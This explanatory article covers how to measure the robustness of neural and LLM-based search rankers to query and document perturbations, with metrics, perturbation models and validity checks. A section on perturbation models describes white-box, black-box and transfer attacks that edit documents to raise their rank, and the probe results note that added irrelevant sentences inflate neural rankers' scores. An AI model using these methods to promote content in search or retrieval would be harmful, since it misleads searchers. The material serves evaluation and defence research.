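# Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Ranking Models to Perturbation

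## What neural rankers do and how their results are scored

A neural ranking model, or neural ranker, is a neural network that scores documents for their relevance to a search query. A search engine then shows the highest-scoring documents first. Neural rankers are used in web search, question answering and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives the retrieved documents and writes an answer from them. Older ranking methods mostly match words in the query with words in the documents. Since 2019, researchers have built rankers on pretrained language models such as BERT (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models*). These networks learn first from a large body of general text and then from examples of the task at hand.

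To test a neural ranker's robustness to perturbation, researchers change the text of a query or document in a way that should not make the ranking worse, then measure how much worse it gets. Interpreting the result requires some knowledge of how a search works and how researchers score its results.

### One query through a two-stage search

To search a collection of 8.8 million passages for the query "who is the bad guy in lord of the rings", a network that reads the query together with each passage would have to run 8.8 million times. Most systems therefore split the work into two stages. A fast retriever searches the whole collection and picks perhaps 100 or 1,000 candidates, then a slower, more accurate reranker reorders them. The reranker cannot recover a passage that the retriever missed.

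The usual non-neural retriever is BM25, a formula that adds up a contribution for each query word a document contains. Rare words contribute more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and matches in long documents count for less. BM25 is fast because an index lists the documents that contain each word. It has trouble with the example query, which says "bad guy", because one relevant passage names the actor who played "the villain Sauron" and BM25 doesn't count "villain" as a match.

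A dense retriever turns the query and each document into a vector, a list of a fixed number of values, and compares the two:

$$\text{rel}(q,d) = \text{sim}(\phi(q), \psi(d))$$

Here φ and ψ are the networks that produce the vectors, and sim is a measure of closeness such as the inner product. The system computes the document vectors in advance, so at search time it only has to encode the query and find the nearest document vectors. Training tends to place "bad guy" and "villain" close together, so a dense retriever can find the Sauron passage. But one vector has to represent a whole passage, and it can lose rare names. Zhao and colleagues give the example of "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?", a query on which BM25 succeeded and an early dense retriever failed.

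The classic neural reranker is the cross-encoder, which reads the query and one document as a single text and outputs a score. Every word of the query can affect how the network represents every word of the document, so a cross-encoder judges relevance better than a system that compares separately computed query and document vectors. Because it needs both texts at once, it can't process documents in advance, and scoring 100 candidates takes 100 runs of the network.

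How much the first stage limits the second depends on the collection and the retriever. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 comparison in which some teams searched the full collection and others only reranked a fixed list of candidates. The best full search beat the best reranking by just 0.9% on documents and 3.6% on passages. Few teams then had a neural first stage, so these figures are a poor guide to what a dense retriever adds today.

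### Large language models as rerankers

A large language model can rerank without any training for the task, because the researcher can put the request in a prompt. There are four common ways to do this. *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking* (Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the setwise way and compared it with the other three. In practice, the four differ mainly in how often the model has to run. The setwise count below is an average that Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured across nine models in *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*. The other counts follow from the procedures.

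| Way of asking | What the prompt holds | What the model returns | Model calls for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The query and one candidate | A probability that the candidate is relevant | 100 |
| Pairwise | The query and two candidates | The more relevant of the two | 9,900 for every pair in both orders; far fewer with a sorting algorithm |
| Listwise | The query and a window of candidates | The candidates' labels in order of relevance | About 10 per pass, if the window moves ten places at a time |
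| Setwise | The query and a small set, at least three | The most relevant candidate in the set | 123 to find the top ten, with sets of three and heapsort |

In pointwise ranking, the researcher usually asks the model whether a passage is relevant and uses the probability it assigns to "yes" as the score. Specialised rerankers work similarly. *Zero-Shot Listwise Document Reranking with a Large Language Model* (2023) describes monoT5, a model trained to output "True" or "False" for each query and document. Pointwise ranking requires access to the model's probabilities, which providers of closed models do not always expose. It also scores each candidate separately, so the scores must be comparable across candidates.

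Listwise ranking starts at the bottom of the retriever's list. The model reorders one window of candidates, then the window moves up and the best candidates move with it. Early models needed windows because they could not process all the candidates at once. Li and colleagues instead put the whole pool of 100 into the prompt and had the model name the best and the worst candidate at each step, which produces a complete ranking in 50 calls, though each call is much longer.

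The choice of prompt matters for robustness. With a pointwise prompt, an edit to one document can change only that document's score. Pairwise, listwise and setwise prompts include other candidates alongside the edited document, so the edit may also change how the model orders those candidates. The order of the candidates also becomes part of the input. Zhuang and colleagues found that setwise ranking was consistent across different starting orders, while the earlier methods were much less consistent.

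### Relevance judgements and the collections

To score a ranking, researchers need relevance judgements, records of how well particular documents answer particular queries. Many come from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For the 2019 track, NIST's assessors judged every passage that any submitted system had placed in its top ten, then more passages that a classifier picked as probably relevant. They graded each passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing the exact answer).

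These grades are careful, but they are opinions. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) stresses that each judgement comes from one particular person, historically in most cases a retired intelligence analyst. Assessors also cannot read millions of passages for each query, so by convention a passage that nobody judged counts as irrelevant, even if it is a good answer.

Five collections recur in robustness tests:

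- MS MARCO has 8.8 million web passages and about 500,000 training queries from Microsoft's search engine Bing, most of them with only one passage marked as relevant.
- TREC Deep Learning 2019 reuses the MS MARCO passages, and a matching set of full documents, and adds the thorough NIST grades for 43 queries in each of the two tasks.
- ANTIQUE, by Hashemi, Zamani and colleagues (2019), holds 2,626 questions from Yahoo! Answers, mostly "how" and "why" questions, with some 34,000 answers that crowd workers graded on four levels.
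- BEIR bundles existing datasets from fields such as biomedicine, finance and argument search, and researchers use it mainly to test rankers on material unlike their training data.
- BRIGHT, which Su, Yen and colleagues (2024) built, has 1,384 queries whose relevant documents share a principle with the query, such as an algorithm or a theorem, and often few of its words; *QReason* (2026) still uses it as its test of rerankers.

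### MRR and nDCG@10

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the first relevant document in each list. For a set of queries Q,

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}$$

where rank_q is the position of the first relevant document for query q. A relevant document in first place earns 1, in second place 0.5, in tenth place 0.1.

The other common score, nDCG@10, uses the grades and covers the first ten places. Each document has a gain that depends on its grade g, and the formula divides that gain by a discount that grows with the rank i:

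$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{2^{g_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad \text{nDCG@10} = \frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{IDCG@10}}$$

IDCG@10 is the DCG@10 of the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The score for a whole test is the average over its queries.

Suppose a ranker returns the following list for the query about the bad guy. The passages at ranks 6 to 10 are not relevant, and the collection has no relevant passages outside this list.

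| Rank | Grade | Gain | Discount | Gain ÷ discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 1.58 | 4.42 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.32 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2.58 | 1.16 |

The DCG@10 is 6.08. The ideal order would put the grades 3, 2 and 1 in the first three places, for a DCG@10 of 7 + 1.89 + 0.50 = 9.39, so nDCG@10 is 6.08 ÷ 9.39 = 0.65. Some evaluation programs use the grade itself as the gain, which gives 0.66 here. MRR depends on which grades count as relevant. The TREC passage task counts 2 and 3, since a passage of grade 1 is on topic but does not answer the question. The first relevant passage is at rank 2, so MRR for this one query is 0.5.

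Small changes near the top of the ranking have a large effect on the scores. If the first two passages swap places, nDCG@10 rises to 0.92 and MRR to 1. If instead the passage at rank 5 drops out of the top ten, nDCG@10 falls to 0.52 and MRR stays at 0.5.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, BM25 averages an nDCG@10 of 0.493 on the 2019 and 2020 TREC queries. Setwise reranking of the BM25 candidates raises the average to 0.545 with the smallest of their nine models and to 0.733 with the largest. Reranking with a language model does not always improve on BM25. In *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025), one listwise method scores 0.756 on the 2019 queries with GPT-4 but 0.471 with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Craswell and colleagues list an untuned BM25 run at 0.506 on the same queries.

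A ranker's score can depend as much on the relevance judgements as on the ranker itself. Craswell and colleagues scored the best passage run of 2019 by reciprocal rank using two sets of labels. It got 0.46 with the sparse MS MARCO labels and 0.93 with the NIST grades. MS MARCO usually marks only one passage per query as relevant, so a system loses credit when it ranks a different good answer first. Both sets of labels gave broadly the same ordering of systems, so the scores are more reliable for comparing systems than for measuring the quality of any one system.

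### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers use "robust" for at least three properties of a ranker. *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets them out, and the survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2025) keeps them with small changes.

One form of robustness is even performance across queries, which means the ranker's scores on individual queries should not vary too much around their average. In the TREC 2019 document task, the best run built on a pretrained language model had an average nDCG@10 29.4% higher than that of the best traditional run, but it did not beat that run on 7 of the 43 queries.

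Another is performance on queries or documents unlike those in training. Su and colleagues reported in 2024 that the retriever then leading a well-known public leaderboard scored 0.590 there but only 0.183 on BRIGHT.

The subject from here on is performance under perturbation. The searcher wants the same thing as before and the relevance judgements still hold, but somebody has misspelled or reworded the query, or edited a document. Liu and colleagues write the condition roughly as

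$$\left|R(f; D) - R(f; D')\right| \le \delta$$

where R is the average score of ranker f, D is the original test set, D′ is the perturbed one, and δ is the largest change that the application can tolerate. Robustness in this sense is always relative to a δ and to a way of producing D′. The border with new data is also blurred. Liu and colleagues reserve this third sense for deliberate attacks and treat user queries of varying quality as new data, although a misspelled copy of a test query is plainly a perturbation of it.

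A high average score gives only R(f; D), the first of the two terms. The test contained no perturbed text, so two rankers that both score 0.73 on clean queries could score 0.70 and 0.50 once the queries contain typing errors. Meeting the condition doesn't show that a ranker is good either. A ranker that orders documents at random would meet it easily, because its score is already too low to fall much.

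Averaging hides damage even when a test includes perturbed text. On a set of 43 queries, if one query's score falls from 0.75 to 0, the average drops by 0.017. That is about as much as good systems ordinarily differ, but the person who typed that query gets a useless page of results. Edits to documents can leave the scores unchanged. For example, if a spammer pushes an irrelevant page up to rank 6 in the list above, neither MRR nor nDCG@10 changes.

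## Deciding which changes a ranker should withstand

The robustness condition does not specify which changes turn the test set D into D′, and that choice can determine whether a ranker counts as robust. Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, ran seven rankers on changed versions of the TREC 2019 queries. Reordering a query's words lowered nDCG@10 by less than 0.01 on average, while spelling mistakes lowered it by 0.25. If an application can tolerate a loss of 0.05, the average ranker in that experiment is robust to reordering but not to misspelling.

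Testing a claim of robustness requires a perturbation model, which defines the allowed changes, how large they may be, and who or what chooses them.

### The parts of a perturbation model

A perturbation can change the query, edit a document already in the collection, or add a new document, and which of these it does affects the scoring. A reworded query keeps the original relevance judgements, but an edited document keeps its judgement only if the edit left the relevant content unchanged. A new document has no judgement and so counts as irrelevant, which means a ranker that puts a good one first appears to have failed.

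The perturbation model also has to say which edits are allowed and how many. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, do this for an attack that replaces words in a document with synonyms. For a document d of M words, the allowed set is

$$B(d,\varepsilon) = \left\{d' : \frac{\text{number of words replaced}}{M} \le \varepsilon\right\}$$

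With ε at 0.05, the attacker may replace three words in a 73-word passage. If every word had five usable synonyms, there would be about 7.8 million allowed versions of the passage. Limiting the number of replaced words only roughly limits the change in meaning, because adding one "not" can reverse what a passage says, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it.

How a change is chosen from the allowed set matters as much as the set itself. The choice may be random, as when a program misspells a random word. It may reflect the mistakes and rewordings that ordinary users tend to make, which vary a lot. In a dataset that Penha and colleagues used, crowd workers wrote an average of 57.7 different queries for the same information need. An author may also edit a document to rank higher, and some of those edits are honest improvements that a ranker should reward. An optimiser, which is a program,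 searches the allowed set for the version that moves the ranking most.

Authors and optimisers can do more if they can see more of the ranker. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes the usual levels of access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the numerical form of a document would affect its score. The attacker changes that form to raise the score, converts the result back into words, and repeats. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit text and look at the output, which might be scores or just a ranked list.

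A transfer attack works around that limit. The attacker sends many queries to the target ranker, trains a substitute model to reproduce the ranked lists, uses white-box methods to find edits that work on the substitute, and then tries those edits on the target. Rankers are convenient to imitate because each query returns a whole list to train on. A ranker that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against white-box ones. A black-box result also means little unless we know how many queries the attacker could send.

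The following table sets out two perturbation models in full: the typing errors that Penha and colleagues generated and the synonym attack from the 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues.

| Part | Typing errors | Synonym attack |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The query | A candidate document |
| Allowed edits | Swapping or replacing characters | Replacing words with synonyms |
| How many | One spelling error | At most a share ε of the words |
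| Who chooses | Chance | An optimiser that looks for the largest gain in score |
| Access | None | The ranker's outputs |

A robustness test needs more than a list of edits. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) measures robustness as the drop in nDCG@10 under paraphrasing, synonyms, adversarial insertion and changes of length. Searchers often paraphrase, but adversarial insertions come from people trying to promote a document. A single score for all these changes would depend on how many of each the test contained.

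### Average loss and worst loss

Let s(q) be a ranker's score on query q, A(q) the set of allowed rewordings of q, and P(q) a probability distribution over that set. The two standard measures of loss are

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{q' \sim P(q)}\big[s(q)-s(q')\big]\Big]$$

$$L_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\max_{q' \in A(q)}\big(s(q)-s(q')\big)\Big]$$

where 𝔼 means the average. They adapt formulas that Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, give for classifiers. For changes to documents, the same formulas work with documents in place of rewordings.

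A hypothetical query scores 0.80, and its five allowed rewordings score 0.80, 0.78, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.20. If all five are equally likely, the average score is 0.646, a loss of 0.154, or about 19% of the original score. The worst rewording loses 0.60, or 75%. Neither loss is typical, because four of the five rewordings lose 12.5% or less and the worst one accounts for over three quarters of the total loss.

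The average loss also depends on P(q), which a tester often has to guess. If only 1% of searchers type the bad rewording and the rest are spread evenly over the other four, the average loss drops to about 6%. The worst loss stays at 75%, because it depends only on which rewordings are in the set.

The right measure depends on who chooses the change. For ordinary typing errors, the average is sensible, provided the test includes errors about as often as people make them. An attacker deliberately picks the worst version, so the worst case is the relevant measure, however rarely an ordinary user would type it.

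Robey and colleagues propose a middle option, ignoring the worst share ρ of the perturbations and reporting the largest loss among the rest. With ρ at 20%, the example query loses 12.5%. They argue that guarding against the worst case is too conservative because a few rare events then determine the result. Their experiments are on image classifiers. The argument is convincing when perturbations occur at random, but much weaker against an optimiser that searches for those rare events.

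Worst loss is also harder to measure. A tester can score all five rewordings of a query, but not 7.8 million versions of every passage. The tester instead searches for damaging versions and reports the worst one found, so the true worst loss may be higher. Alternatively, the tester can choose a level of damage and measure the smallest edit that causes it. For classifiers, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines adversarial robustness by the smallest change that flips the predicted label, and separately defines robustness to random noise. The equivalent for a ranker would be the fewest word replacements that put a document in the top ten.

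The gap between average and worst-case effects also appears in real queries. In the experiments of Penha and colleagues, reordering a query's words lowered scores by less than 0.01 on average, but changing "right pelvic pain causes" to "causes pelvic pain right" lowered a BERT reranker's score on that query by 0.18, or 46%. The average also understates BERT's sensitivity to word order, because the seven rankers included BM25 and KNRM, an early neural ranker, and word order has no effect on either.

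### Same order or same quality

A tester can demand that a perturbation leave the documents in the same order, or only that it leave the results as good as before. Liu and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, call the stricter demand perturbation invariance: no allowed edit to a candidate document may change the ranking. For a query q, they count an error if

$$\pi_f(q,d) \neq \pi_f(q,d') \quad \text{for some } d' \in B(d,\varepsilon)$$

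where π_f is the position that ranker f gives the document. The formula contains no relevance judgements, so it also works on documents that nobody has judged. They prove that this error rate is at least as high as the one they ultimately want to reduce, which covers only documents that start in the right position and that an edit could push out of it. Training for the same order therefore also limits the damage to correctly placed documents, but it penalises many harmless moves as well.

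A complete change in the top results can be harmless. Suppose twenty passages answer a common question equally well and all have grade 2, while nothing else in the collection is relevant. The original query returns ten of them and a rewording returns the other ten. Both lists have an nDCG@10 of 1 but share no passages, so the ranker meets the requirement for quality despite completely failing the one for order.

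Rank-biased overlap would give these two lists a score of 0. It averages the shares of documents that two lists have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, with more weight on the top. It needs no relevance judgements, as *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) points out, so a tester can run it on large numbers of queries.

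*A Family of Rank Similarity Measures based on Maximized Effectiveness Difference* (2014) describes how scores such as nDCG can become inaccurate when a change brings up unjudged documents. If overlap changes a lot but nDCG@10 changes little, it is worth reading the new documents before drawing any conclusion.

Some changes to a ranking's order improve it. In the TREC 2019 experiments of Penha and colleagues, picking the best version of each query with hindsight would have raised nDCG@10 by 0.08. A test that requires the order to stay the same would count such a gain as a failure. The robustness condition would too, because it takes the absolute value of the difference. Testing only for losses means leaving out the absolute value.

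A ranker can also keep its results in the same order while their quality falls, but only if the relevance judgements have changed. Suppose the top result for "museums open on Mondays" is a museum's page, and the museum edits "open on Mondays" to "closed on Mondays". If the ranker leaves the page in first place, the order is unchanged but the top result is no longer relevant.

### Changes that a ranker should notice

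In the museum case, the ranker ignores a change that should matter, which is the opposite of fragility. A test made up only of harmless changes can't detect this fault. The fault even improves the ranker's score on such a test, because a ranker that uses only half the words in a document will not react to edits in the other half.

MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *ABNIRML*, built a set of probes to find out what rankers react to. Each probe uses many samples, and each sample consists of a query and two passages that differ mainly in one respect. Some pairs are real passages that match on one property, such as length, and differ on another. In others, one passage is an edited copy of its partner. The rest come from datasets for other tasks, such as clumsy sentences with fluent corrections. The ranker scores both passages, and the sample counts as

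$$\text{effect} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } R(q,d_1)-R(q,d_2) > \tau \\ -1 & \text{if } R(q,d_1)-R(q,d_2) < -\tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where R is the ranker's score for a passage and τ is a threshold that screens out differences too small to matter. Rankers use different scales, so each gets its own threshold: the median gap between neighbouring scores in its top ten. The result of a probe is the average effect, from −1 to 1.

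The figures below come from 7,295 to 9,260 samples per probe, built from the 43 TREC 2019 passage queries. A negative number means that the ranker scores the original passage higher, and a positive number means that it scores the edited copy higher. BERT and T5 are cross-encoders here, and EPIC is a BERT-based ranker that processes the query and the document separately.

| Edit to the passage | BM25 | BERT | T5 | EPIC |
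|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.72 | −0.82 |
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Remove punctuation and very common words | 0.00 | +0.18 | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Add a sentence from a non-relevant passage | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.43 | +0.46 |

The −0.38 for BERT is the share of samples in which it scored the shuffled copy clearly higher minus the share in which it scored the original clearly higher. It does not mean that scores fell by 38%. An average near zero can also hide clear score differences in both directions. When MacAvaney and colleagues replaced relevant passages with the text of the query, EPIC averaged only +0.08, but it scored the query text clearly higher in 1,321 of 2,501 samples and the passage clearly higher in 1,129.

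Shuffling the words makes a passage nearly unreadable, so a ranker should lower its score, and doing so isn't a sign of fragility. BERT responds more strongly when the passage is relevant (−0.66) than when it isn't (−0.28). The added sentence is more worrying because it doesn't help the searcher, yet all three neural rankers tend to score the passage higher for it, even when the passage was already relevant. An author could add such sentences to raise a passage's score.

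### Shuffling every passage

The probes compare a passage with an edited copy of itself, so they don't show how a whole ranking changes. If every passage is equally scrambled, all the scores might fall by similar amounts and the order might change little. Rau and Kamps (2022), in *The Role of Complex NLP in Transformers for Text Ranking?*, tested this with a BERT cross-encoder on the TREC 2020 passage queries. They shuffled the words within each query and within each passage.

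The cross-encoder's nDCG@10 fell 25%, from 0.690 on normal text to 0.518 on shuffled text, which was still higher than BM25's 0.480. Rau and Kamps then trained a second copy on shuffled text, and it scored 0.667 on shuffled text. A third version, trained and tested without information about word positions, scored 0.663. On a separate collection of news articles, this third version scored slightly higher than the ordinary cross-encoder, 0.462 against 0.443.

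Rau and Kamps conclude that syntax plays no critical role in how well BERT reranks, while MacAvaney and colleagues conclude that BERT makes use of word order. Both can be right. A cross-encoder trained on normal text relies on word order and ranks worse when it is removed, but these collections can be ranked almost as well without it, presumably because few of their queries depend on it. A high nDCG@10 on these collections is therefore poor evidence that a ranker can tell "flights from Oslo to Rome" from "flights from Rome to Oslo".

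These word-order results cover rankers from about 2020 to 2022, mostly built on BERT or T5. They do not include the large language models that researchers now use as rerankers.

### Negation, where one word decides

The NevIR benchmark tests newer models on negation. It pairs two nearly identical passages that differ in a negation, with one query for each. A ranker gets credit only if it puts the right passage first for both queries, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. A ranker that ignores the negation tends to put the same passage first both times, which gets only one query right. A score far below 25% is therefore a sign of insensitivity to negation.

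van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, found many such scores on the 1,380 test pairs. TF-IDF, a word-matching formula like BM25, got 2.0%. All but one of the dense retrievers stayed below 25%, and the exception, GritLM-7B, reached 39.0%. Among cross-encoders, the 3-billion-parameter version of monoT5 got 50.6%. Used as listwise rerankers, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 70.1% and its reasoning model o3-mini 77.3%, against 100% for people. The language models in this comparison date from early 2025 or before, and some of the small ones did no better than guessing.

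Training on negation helps rankers handle it but harms their ordinary retrieval. After training on NevIR, one dense retriever's score on that benchmark rose from 11.1% to 50.1%, but its MRR@10 on MS MARCO was only 0.06. When van den Elsen and colleagues chose when to stop training by the average of both scores, the retriever scored 48.9% on NevIR and 0.20 on MS MARCO.

NevIR is limited because it compares two passages in isolation. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the pairs back among the other candidates that three retrievers had found. They trained a small ranker only on which passage of each pair should rank higher, then compared it with a simple weighted sum of the retrievers' scores. For single queries, the trained ranker placed the right passage above the other slightly more often (56.6% against 52.3%), but it put that passage at rank 92 on average,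 compared with rank 4 for the weighted sum.

A reranker built on Qwen3-14B, an open language model, ordered 59.0% of the pairs correctly for both queries, compared with 10.8% for the weighted sum, and raised the MRR of the right passage from 0.576 to 0.751. Qwen graded each passage from 0 to 4, and the weighted sum broke ties. Qwen gave both passages the same grade for 27% of the queries, and those queries account for 61% of the remaining mistakes.

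## Making changed queries that keep their meaning

The original relevance judgements apply to a reworded query only if the rewording keeps the meaning. One program that Penha and colleagues used to reword queries turned "what is dark energy" into "what is blackness energy". Poor performance on the second query doesn't show that a ranker lacks robustness, because the meaning has changed. Penha and colleagues checked their generated queries by hand, which makes their study a good one to follow step by step.

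### Six ways in which people's queries differ

Penha and colleagues began with queries that people had written for UQV100, a test collection with 100 search topics from the TREC web tracks of 2013 and 2014. Crowd workers read a short backstory for each topic and wrote the query they would use. In one backstory, the searcher has heard about a cheap computer, the Raspberry Pi, and wonders what it costs. Any two queries for the same backstory form a pair, and UQV100 contains about 365,000 pairs.

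Three of the researchers independently sorted 100 pairs by how the two queries differed, then compared results and agreed on five categories. They added misspelling as a sixth because the makers of UQV100 had already corrected its spelling. Then they labelled another 550 pairs to see how common each category was.

| Category | Example pair | Share of labels | Keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
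| Paraphrasing | "cures for a bald spot" / "cures for baldness" | 33% | Yes |
| Generalisation or specialisation | "american civil war" / "number of battles in south carolina during civil war" | 26% | No |
| Naturality (question or keywords) | "how does zinc relate to wilson's disease" / "zinc wilson's disease" | 18% | Yes |
| Aspect change | "what types of spiders can bite you while gardening" / "signs of spider bite" | 17% | No |
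| Ordering | "carotid cavernous fistula treatment" / "treatment carotid cavernous fistula" | 6% | Yes |
| Misspelling | "raspberry pi" / "raspeberry pi" | Unknown | Yes |

Paraphrasing, naturality, ordering and misspelling change a query's wording but not its meaning. With an aspect change, the searcher may have the same problem in mind but asks a different question. A good ranker should return different pages for "signs of spider bite" than for a question about which spiders bite. It should also return different pages when a query is much broader or narrower than the original. Penha and colleagues therefore sensibly left both kinds of change out of their tests. But together they account for 43% of the labels, so the tests cover only part of how people's queries for the same need vary.

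The categories also overlap. All three researchers labelled 25 of the pairs, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.42. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of cases on which people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Given the category frequencies in the table, chance agreement would be around 24%, so a kappa of 0.42 means people agreed on roughly 56% of the pairs. They disagreed most over naturality and paraphrasing. Confusing those two does not make a query invalid, since both keep the meaning, but it makes results reported by category less reliable.

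### Ten query generators

Penha and colleagues assembled ten generators for the four categories of variation that keep a query's meaning. Each generator takes a query and returns one variation, with a single small change where possible. The examples in the table are variations of the query "what is durable medical equipment consist of". The last two columns show the share of valid variations for the 43 TREC 2019 queries and the 200 ANTIQUE queries.

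| Category | What the generator does | Valid, TREC 2019 | Valid, ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Swaps two neighbouring letters ("mdeical") | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Misspelling | Replaces a letter with a random character ("medycal") | 97.7% | 91.0% |
| Misspelling | Replaces a letter with one close to it on the keyboard ("xonsist") | 97.7% | 98.5% |
| Naturality | Removes very common words such as "what" and "of" | 86.0% | 99.5% |
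| Naturality | Uses a T5 model to shorten the query to a title | 81.4% | 68.0% |
| Ordering | Swaps two random words | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrasing | Translates the query into German and back ("sustainable" for "durable") | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Paraphrasing | Uses a T5 model trained on pairs of equivalent questions | 60.5% | 52.5% |
| Paraphrasing | Replaces a word with its nearest neighbour among word vectors ("medicinal") | 62.8% | 62.0% |
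| Paraphrasing | Replaces a word with its first synonym in WordNet, a lexical database ("long lasting") | 37.2% | 35.5% |

The title generator learned from 1,322 TREC topics that have both a long description and a short title. It sometimes cuts too much, as when it shortened "if i had a bad breath what should i do" to "if i had a". WordNet swaps fail when a word has a special sense in its context. For example, changing "what is a active margin" to "what is a active border" loses the geological meaning.

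### How the researchers checked validity

A variation was valid only if it meant the same as the original query and differed from it in a way that fit the generator's category. Penha and colleagues manually checked only the variations from the naturality and paraphrasing generators. These generators produced 1,458 variations, of which 87 were exact copies of the original query and were automatically marked invalid. They judged the other 1,371 themselves and accepted 892, or 65%.

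The misspelling and ordering generators have much higher rates because Penha and colleagues automatically counted their output as valid, except where a misspelling generator had left the query unchanged. The 100% rate for swapping neighbouring letters is therefore an assumption. It is usually safe, but such a swap can turn "clinical trial" into "clinical trail". The assumption is weaker for word order, since swapping the cities in a flight search reverses the trip.

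The rate of 53.5% for back-translation also combines two kinds of failure, because some of the invalid variations changed the query's meaning and others were copies of the query. Copies keep the meaning but don't test robustness, and including them pulls the measured loss towards zero. A validity check should count them separately.

Some of the accepted variations are debatable too. Penha and colleagues list "sustainable" and "long lasting" medical equipment as valid rewordings of the example query. But in American health insurance, "durable medical equipment" is a fixed term for things like wheelchairs and hospital beds, and neither rewording clearly refers to those. They also set out to produce queries that a user might write, but neither condition tests for that. Their ordering example, "medical is durable what equipment consist of", counts as valid, though it is hard to imagine anyone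 typing it.

The kappa of 0.42 measures agreement only on how to sort the UQV100 pairs into categories, and Penha and colleagues give no agreement figure for the validity judgements. A more careful check would have at least two people judge each variation without seeing the ranker's scores, and report how often they disagreed.

### How invalid variants distort the loss

Let v be the share of variants that are valid. If a tester scores every variant, the average loss is

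$$L_{\text{reported}} = v\,L_{\text{valid}} + (1-v)\,L_{\text{invalid}}$$

Suppose that 37% of the variants are valid and lose 0.05 on average, while the rest lose 0.30. These losses are invented, but the validity rate is close to that of the WordNet generator. The reported loss depends on what the tester does with the invalid variants:

| Treatment of invalid variants | Calculation | Reported loss |
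|---|---|---|
| Score them with the rest | 0.37 × 0.05 + 0.63 × 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Put the original query in their place | 0.37 × 0.05 + 0.63 × 0 | 0.02 |
| Leave them out | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Scoring every variant, including the invalid ones, makes the ranker look about four times as fragile as it is, while replacing invalid variants with the original query makes it look more robust than it is. Leaving out the invalid variants measures robustness correctly for the remaining queries, as long as the score before perturbation covers the same queries. But only 16 of the 43 TREC queries had a valid WordNet variant, and those may be atypical queries with easy synonyms.

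Small errors in the validity check also matter. If the judges in this example accept one in ten invalid variants, the loss among accepted variants rises from 0.05 to about 0.09.

Penha and colleagues write that their main results use the original query in place of each invalid variant, so the losses there should be lower bounds. They also report an average drop of about 20% for valid variants alone. Their figures do not quite fit this description. The main TREC results show an average loss of 0.10 over the seven rankers and four paraphrasing generators, but the separate average for paraphrasing, which should cover only valid variants, is 0.08. The main results should show the smaller loss, because 80 of the 172 paraphrases were invalid and replacing them with the original query should have caused no loss. The main results may include some invalid variants. The stated total of 2,040 valid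 variants is also 200 more than the sum of the counts for each generator.

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer retrievers with these same kinds of variation (misspelling, reordering, synonyms, paraphrasing and naturality) and found that synonyms remained a problem across model families. That finding is weaker if many of the substituted words were not real synonyms.

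### Stricter checks on text classifiers

Research on text classifiers had already shown how much validity can matter. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues re-examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changes. TextFooler changed a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label switched from positive to negative, which seems correct for the new text.

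Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they agreed that changes to a text preserved its meaning. They proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid example. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Earlier studies often asked instead whether the two texts were similar, and people may say yes even when one changed word gives the texts different meanings.

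Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They required greater similarity between each word and its replacement and between the whole texts, and they added a grammar checker. They set both similarity thresholds using human ratings. On the three datasets where people rated the new examples, the average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

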